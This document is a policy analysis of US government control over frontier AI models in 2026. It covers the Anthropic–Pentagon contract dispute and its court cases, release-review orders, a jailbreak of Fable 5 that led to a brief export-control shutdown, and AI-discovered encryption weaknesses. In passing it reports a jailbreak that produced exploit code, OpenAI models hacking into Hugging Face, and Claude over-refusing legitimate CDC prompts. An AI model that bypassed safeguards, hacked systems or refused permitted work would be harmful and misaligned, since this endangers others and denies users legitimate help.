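The company and its service each need approval. After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. In June 2025, officials also authorised Claude at the highest cloud security levels for unclassified information, including sensitive information that the government restricts but doesn't classify.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records that *The Intercept* obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfighting, and these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon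 on 27 February 2026. By September, military staff were using ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in Maven, a system that Palantir supplies.

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a separate platform for unclassified work, in December 2025. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). ChatGPT first went through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), even though the platform holds no classified information.

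Anthropic also applies different safeguards to national security customers. For the commercial Claude, it trains the model to behave well, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The monitoring software on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that fire without human involvement.

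The commercial version can be too restrictive even for civilian agencies. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like questions about biological weapons. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

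A copy of a model does not change once it is running on a Pentagon system. After Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Updating the model means training a new one to replace it. Before the Pentagon approves the replacement, its staff and the cloud companies test it on realistic prompts and compare its behaviour with set baselines and people's answers. The Pentagon therefore has firm control over the copy it holds but very little over how a company trains the next model.

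### Two ways to add secrets

A commercial model lacks the information in an agency's classified files. The safer way to supply it is retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up the information when someone asks a question.

German gives the example of an intelligence analyst working on Iraq who asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software first searches a protected library of documents that she is cleared to read. The library indexes passages by meaning, so the search can find a relevant report even if it uses different words from her question. The software then gives the model her question and the relevant reports, and the model writes an answer. Afterwards the software can delete the exchange. The model's weights have not changed, so the next user gets the same model without her reports. If she asks for the names of American agents in China, the search finds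 nothing, because the library contains only documents she is cleared to read.

The drawback is that the model can use only the documents the search returns. If a report from another department is relevant to the user's question but she is not allowed to read it, the model will not take it into account.

A model trained on all of an agency's files could make such connections. But training adjusts the model's weights, which all its users share. Nobody knows how to mark the weights that encode secrets about China and hide them from an analyst who works on Iraq. With the right prompts, a user might get the model to repeat documents he was never cleared to see. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all the secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". His argument is a good one, though he benefits from it because he runs a company that prepares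 documents for protected libraries.

An agency could train a separate model for each group of people with the same access. It would then have to maintain many models and retrain them all whenever it switched to a better base model.

Training on classified documents would also make the new weights classified. Under the Obama administration's order on classification, information that restates a secret in a new form is still classified. Since nobody can show that a model will never repeat its training documents, an agency would have to protect the weights as carefully as the most sensitive of those documents. The company that supplied the base model could keep selling it but could not use the retrained version to improve its commercial products.

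The Pentagon seems to want to train AI models on secret data. German mentions a report in early 2026 that it was discussing the idea, which drew immediate criticism. A Pentagon official told him that the department wanted AI tools at all classification levels, but would not discuss the timeline or the software design. It is therefore unclear whether the Pentagon would train one shared model or several separate ones, which matters more for need-to-know restrictions than almost anything else about the plan.

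### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services.

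Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them. Michael later told the court that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called them in real time.

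According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested the complaint arose from a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

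On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. As an alternative, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

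Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal decision followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and writing that they were "very close".

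Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It won in one and lost in the other.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's actions, and on 27 August she ruled against most of them. The 2010 law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By the second ruling, the government had mostly abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had acted without giving it a chance to respond. She struck down the designation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's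 order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington reviews decisions under it. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case because of the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

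Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. Anthropic could not access a deployed copy, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not be expected to use old models forever. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, rather than for its views on AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers deliberate deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes.

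In their rulings, Lin gave most weight to the copy already on the network, which Anthropic could not alter and the Pentagon could test, while Katsas was more worried about the next version. The Pentagon would test that version too, but tests may not reveal every situation in which a model might refuse to work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label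 Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

The government never completely stopped dealing with Anthropic. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Claude Mythos Preview. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier that forbids certain uses takes part of that decision from them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a company the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Katsas raised the possibility that an overly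 constrained model could shut down during an operation.

Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions. It argues that it knows better than its customers where Claude fails, and that it can decline to sell a product for a job the product cannot do safely. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon could have bought from another company. The Pentagon's arguments are a good reason to buy elsewhere, but a much weaker reason to label an American company a security threat. Henderson pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. But Anthropic's two bans probably protected the public less than either side implied, because they existed only in a contract and the company could not see whether the Pentagon was following them.

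### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy on 5 June 2026, when he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, explain its main demands:

- National security agencies must adopt AI faster, which in practice means giving more of their staff the newest commercial models.
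- They must quickly bring in several competing suppliers, so that no single company becomes a choke point.
- No company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology.

The memo also prohibits unlawful domestic surveillance and gives the Pentagon 90 days to revise its rules on autonomous weapons. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, notes that the memo does not settle who decides what counts as lawful. He wants Congress to write the limits into law, which would address part of Amodei's complaint without giving a company a veto.

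An isolated copy on a government network already meets the rule against disabling a system. The rule is harder to meet when the company runs the model on its own computers. The rule doesn't require a company to supply its next model in either case.

Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company. Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute, since that model might have fallen behind its rivals. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the classified work that used Anthropic's models had already moved to other suppliers. The move took roughly six months, so the Pentagon can replace a single company fairly quickly. This would be much harder if all the leading companies insisted on the same limit.

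### Is classified AI splitting off for good?

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that commercial AI and classified AI are permanently diverging. He expects the classified track to use different data, follow different rules and develop abilities that the public cannot see or measure. He also thinks governments will prefer open-weight models, because no company can withdraw a model whose weights the government holds.

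Commercial and classified AI systems have already separated to some extent. Claude Gov had different usage rules from the commercial Claude, and protected libraries give classified systems information that no commercial customer has. Training on secret data would separate the two much further, because the resulting weights could never be used in a commercial product.

But Grogan was writing in March 2026, days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The Pentagon then replaced Anthropic's model with other companies' commercial models, which counts against his view. Nguyen describes the government as a customer for a technology it "cannot replicate". Even a model retrained on secrets would start from a commercial base, and the agency would have to either keep it as it aged or start again from a newer one. That looks more like a series of temporary branches of commercial models than a separate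 line of development.

Government users may also be behind the public. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let staff build AI agents or connect the models to their email. This is one person's estimate about an unclassified platform, but it is evidence against the idea that the government has a secret lead.

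Grogan's case for open-weight models depends on his claim that they have caught up with the best closed models. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind, and most of them are Chinese, which makes them an awkward choice for the Pentagon. Holding the weights does give a government more control, as Grogan says, but the Pentagon already gets much of that control from an isolated copy of a closed model.

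A lasting split would probably require either the government to train its own frontier models from scratch or companies to reserve their best models for government use. Executive Order 14409 takes a small step towards the second option by letting chosen organisations use some models before general release, but those models are still meant to reach the public.

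## Government control over the release of frontier models in 2026

Between April and August 2026, the US government went from testing frontier models to influencing when companies released them and who could use them first. It did not build a rival model or, as far as the public knows, classify an existing one.

### From Mythos to the executive order

In April, Anthropic chose to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology and science advisers, later said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought this had worried everyone, though he conceded it was partly true, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI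 and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by 5 May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos. Officials could therefore no longer deal with the problem by negotiating with one company.

That month the Commerce Department announced agreements for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Commerce described the agreements as covering testing and research rather than permission to release a model.

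President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and choose the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on exceeds the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
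3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any outside organisation gets the model.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", which can use the model before the general public.

An earlier draft of the executive order asked for 90 days of government access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The public may still wait much longer than 30 days for a new model. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that general release typically follows the trusted-partner phase, and the order sets no limit on how long that phase can last.

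The order also does not specify what officials may do with a model during those 30 days besides test it. It leaves the rules on use and confidentiality to a later framework. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so a month with a model that finds unknown software flaws could be very valuable to it.

The assurance in Section 3(c) that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing is limited, because another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

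### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic says it had already worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The directive required it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, who normally keep access to a product under export controls.

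In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

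Officials seem to have feared something worse. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the press reported that a US company had warned that the method unlocked the model's unrestricted hacking abilities. If that had been true, the public would effectively have had access to Mythos 5, and a quick shutdown would have been reasonable.

Anthropic denies this, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also saw no factual basis for the directive. Under the 2020 satellite rule, the availability of much the same capability from a foreign company would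 have been a strong reason not to restrict Fable 5.

### Was using Fable an export?

Commerce can use this kind of letter to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence. Lutnick relied on both a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The regulation covers particular countries, including China and Russia, but the directive applied to foreign nationals from every country.

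It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that in three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

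Commerce could reply that access exposes a model to distillation by foreign laboratories, and so gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Commerce's rules do not treat showing a foreign national a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though an expert can, with considerable work, reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of distilling a model is hard to distinguish from the possibility of reconstructing source code.

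Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. As in the cases of *The Progressive* and Daniel Bernstein, the courts may now never decide whether the government had the power to impose them.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the public version, stayed offline, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This order makes some sense if officials cared mainly about who used the model, since they could vet a short list of infrastructure companies but not the whole public.

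The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the government. It had planned a general launch but limited the release because the Trump administration asked it to. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

| Model | First release | Restriction | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
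| Fable 5 | 9 June, to the public | Offline from 12 June | 1 July, worldwide |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, to Glasswing partners | Offline from 12 June | 26 June, for some US organisations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June, to about 20 customers | Government-approved customers only | 9 July, general launch |

Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter of 30 June that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests from legitimate customers during ordinary programming.

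Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government testing. It was still coordinating with the government on which other American and foreign partners could have Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed a licence.

OpenAI waited less time. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given GPT-5.6 the "green light", and the general launch followed the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model later that month.

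### Who chooses the trusted partners?

Under the executive order, developers and officials are supposed to choose trusted partners together. On 17 July, CNBC reported that the White House was taking over the decision. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) states that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners in their early-access programmes. The White House said that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

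The reports differ on whether the government was already controlling access to frontier models. Constantin says it was already dictating access through a programme called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026), summarising the same CNBC report, describes Gold Eagle as a new clearinghouse that would have this authority. The executive order called for an AI clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. If Gold Eagle is that clearinghouse, it has gained much more power than the order gave it.

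Early access to such a model can be valuable. A bank on the list can find and fix its own security flaws before criminals get the model, while a bank that officials leave off has to wait. A security company on the list can offer its customers a service that its competitors cannot. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in June that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law or oversight.

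### The framework nobody published

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. The executive order classifies the benchmark and threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that just because the framework was unclassified did not mean the government would broadcast it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

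Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended a White House meeting to review it. Forlini reports that various smaller companies also attended, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

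The public knows about the framework's contents mainly from people who had seen or heard about them. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. A mixed group of officials then reviews it in a high-security environment that logs access, and the developer may have to limit its own employees' use of it during the review.

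Testing a nearly finished model produces results more relevant to the product customers will get, but officials then find any problem when the company is most eager to launch. A month of tests also cannot cover everything. Just Security contrasts AI with drugs. Scientists can test a compound with a known formula, but a model's behaviour also depends on later training, how people prompt it, and what other systems it can use.

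On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress, asked President Trump to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but asked the government to disclose its standards, requirements and procedures.

It seems sensible to keep the benchmark's questions secret but publish how long a review takes and how a company can challenge the result. Publishing the questions could let a developer train a model to get a particular score, and might show attackers which abilities worry the NSA most. It is much harder to see how information about timing and appeals would help a criminal.

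Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework in September. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5 before launch, might not be able to do the same for later models.

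### The Accord and the auditors

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety promises. A task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the task force had told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

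The Accord initially had no deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on dates for four of its goals, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing the date. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

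These promises address a gap in the release process, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in an incident involving an unreleased model. A review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent this. The auditors could help, but the companies will hire them, and it isn't clear how much they will be able to see or publish.

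### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that government control over frontier models amounts to licensing. Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article on the framework's open questions, accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. But he argues that the administration now sets the standards, influences who gets early access, and decides when the public can have a model. He also argues that after Commerce forced Fable 5 offline, other companies could hardly treat a government request as optional.

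The administration responds that the process is voluntary, and the text of the order supports this. A developer can legally skip the review, and Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats voluntary participation as a weakness, since a major developer could decline to take part.

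OpenAI's experience is the best evidence for Conner's view. The company wanted a general launch and thought its model was safe enough, but it waited about two weeks for officials to agree. It had seen the government shut down a competitor's product two weeks earlier.

Conner's claim that the administration punishes companies for refusing its requests is weaker, at least for Fable 5. Anthropic had cooperated with government testing before launch, and the framework did not yet exist. A report of a jailbreak triggered the directive. Conner reasonably points out that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon contract, but nobody has shown that this dispute caused the directive. Other companies may conclude that cooperating does not protect them either.

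"Licensing" may be too generous a term. An American company that wants to operate an imaging satellite can read the criteria, knows when officials must decide, and can demand a licence if they miss the deadline, but an AI developer has none of these protections. Heath (2026) makes a similar complaint in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, arguing that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids the usual rulemaking process.

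Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Conner imagines officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

Many of the critics do want the government to have some power over releases. Anthropic thinks officials should be able to block an unsafe model under a clear and fair process set by law. Conner would let the President restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Trahan has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight in a civilian agency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more worried about the burden on companies and thinks the result could be more arbitrary than President Biden's approach to AI.

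### Smaller companies and open-weight models

Smaller developers complain that the largest companies commented on the rules and know roughly what officials expect, while a start-up may have to guess whether its next model is covered. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy therefore helps the companies already ahead.

The framework reportedly exempts developers of open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). They avoid the delay, which could help them catch up. But Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and they are unsure whether they could submit a model for review voluntarily.

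The exemption for open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a check before release matters more for it than for a closed model like Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off. The best defence of the exemption is that open-weight models are some months behind closed ones, so defenders may have used a closed model to prepare by the time an open-weight model gains a dangerous ability.

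A voluntary American review would also do little about the leading Chinese open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was "never going to be the right tool" for them. If American companies had to delay their open-weight models, customers could download Chinese ones instead.

### A delay and a guest list

Commercial development still comes first under this arrangement. Companies pay for and develop the models, then sell the same products they submitted for review, sometimes with stronger safeguards. The government delays the public launch and helps decide who gets access before it. The criteria are secret, but there is no separate line of classified development.

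Reviewing commercial models gives the government influence without the cost of developing its own models, but it depends on companies continuing to build new models and share them with officials.

The restrictions were also much shorter than those on nuclear power or encryption. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached the public 13 days after its limited release. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic improved its safeguards, not because a foreign company had caught up. However, Anthropic's tests suggest that foreign models could already do what had caused the alarm.

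A few weeks may be enough for a power company to fix the worst flaws in its software, but not for a hospital that has to replace old equipment. Nothing in the order prevents officials from extending the trusted-partner phase. But OpenAI matched Mythos Preview about a month after Anthropic announced it, so a long delay would achieve little unless it applied to every company with a comparable model. Each extra month would also give companies more reason to test in court whether the government can make them wait.

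## AI discoveries about encryption and the NSA

The review process that President Trump set up in June covers models that companies want to release. By the autumn, officials also faced a problem with unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were finding weaknesses in encryption that people already rely on. The companies still own these models, but officials want to protect a piece of mathematics that the models worked out.

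### What officials and the companies have said

On 2 December 2026 the NSA issued a joint statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. According to the statement, American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. Officials had consulted the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the companies or the ciphers.

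The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Quantum computers, which are still experimental, could eventually break RSA and similar methods. Post-quantum ciphers use different mathematics that should resist them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes this second release, in which the NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat". Both descriptions can be right if the danger is serious but some way off.

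Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the move that day. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They said the weaknesses had always existed and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

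A software company can often fix an ordinary flaw by sending out a patch. Fixing a mathematical weakness in encryption usually requires longer keys or a different cipher, so everyone using the old keys or cipher has to change, often at the same time as the people they communicate with.

### What unnamed sources say

The companies' statement does not mention a pause in research. Reports of a pause come from unnamed sources, and most of the detail is in a Reuters story of 6 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They said Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

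Other reports broadly agree. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA wanted only a small team that coordinates closely with the agency to do any further work. It also cites The Information, which reported that OpenAI's research leader, Mark Chen, barred staff in mid-November from applying the company's models to mathematics that might defeat encryption. Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

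VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the private talks date back to the summer and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. He is less certain than Reuters about the pause, and writes that it is unclear whether all the companies stopped.

The pause is therefore fairly well supported, though the newsrooms may have shared some sources. The NSA's plans for future research rest on much less, namely the two people who spoke to Reuters. They said the agency was considering three measures:

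- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers with commercial models.

The sources said the NSA had shared these proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' questions.

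In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results. His comments were consistent with the reports, but he did not confirm the pause or the proposals.

VandeHei also claims that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. If so, the release process is stricter than the published order suggests. But he does not name the models or say who told him.

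### How serious are the weaknesses?

Outsiders disagree about what the models found. VandeHei writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The *Financial Times*, as relayed by Faisal, cites two people who said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, which uses a 2,048-bit key to protect websites, banking and email.

Elliptic-curve cryptography, another public-key method, is under more suspicion than RSA and needs much shorter keys. Christopher Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) collects the main clues. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet, was "broken". Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, thinks the hidden discovery may be an attack on 256-bit curves that works on ordinary computers.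 Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Cryptographers may call a cipher broken when they find an attack substantially faster than the best one its designers allowed for, even if that attack is still impractical. A curve could be broken in this sense while every bank that uses it remains safe for now. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories and regards the change of ciphers as a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

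The official silence also causes harm, because a bank that doesn't know which cipher is weak cannot tell which systems to replace first. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems offline.

### Restricting a subject instead of a model

The reported proposals would divide commercial from classified work by subject, which is unusual. A company could keep selling a model for programming, medicine and most mathematics while one subject became restricted. Officials would not have to classify the model or take it off the market, as they effectively did with Fable 5.

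This would cost the companies little revenue, but it could be very hard on their researchers. US AI companies employ many foreign experts, and Reuters reports that the companies would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve key research for American staff. One of its sources said some non-American cryptographers might even lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The NSA's voluntary review of papers in 1981 was much milder, because an author could reject the agency's advice and publish anyway.

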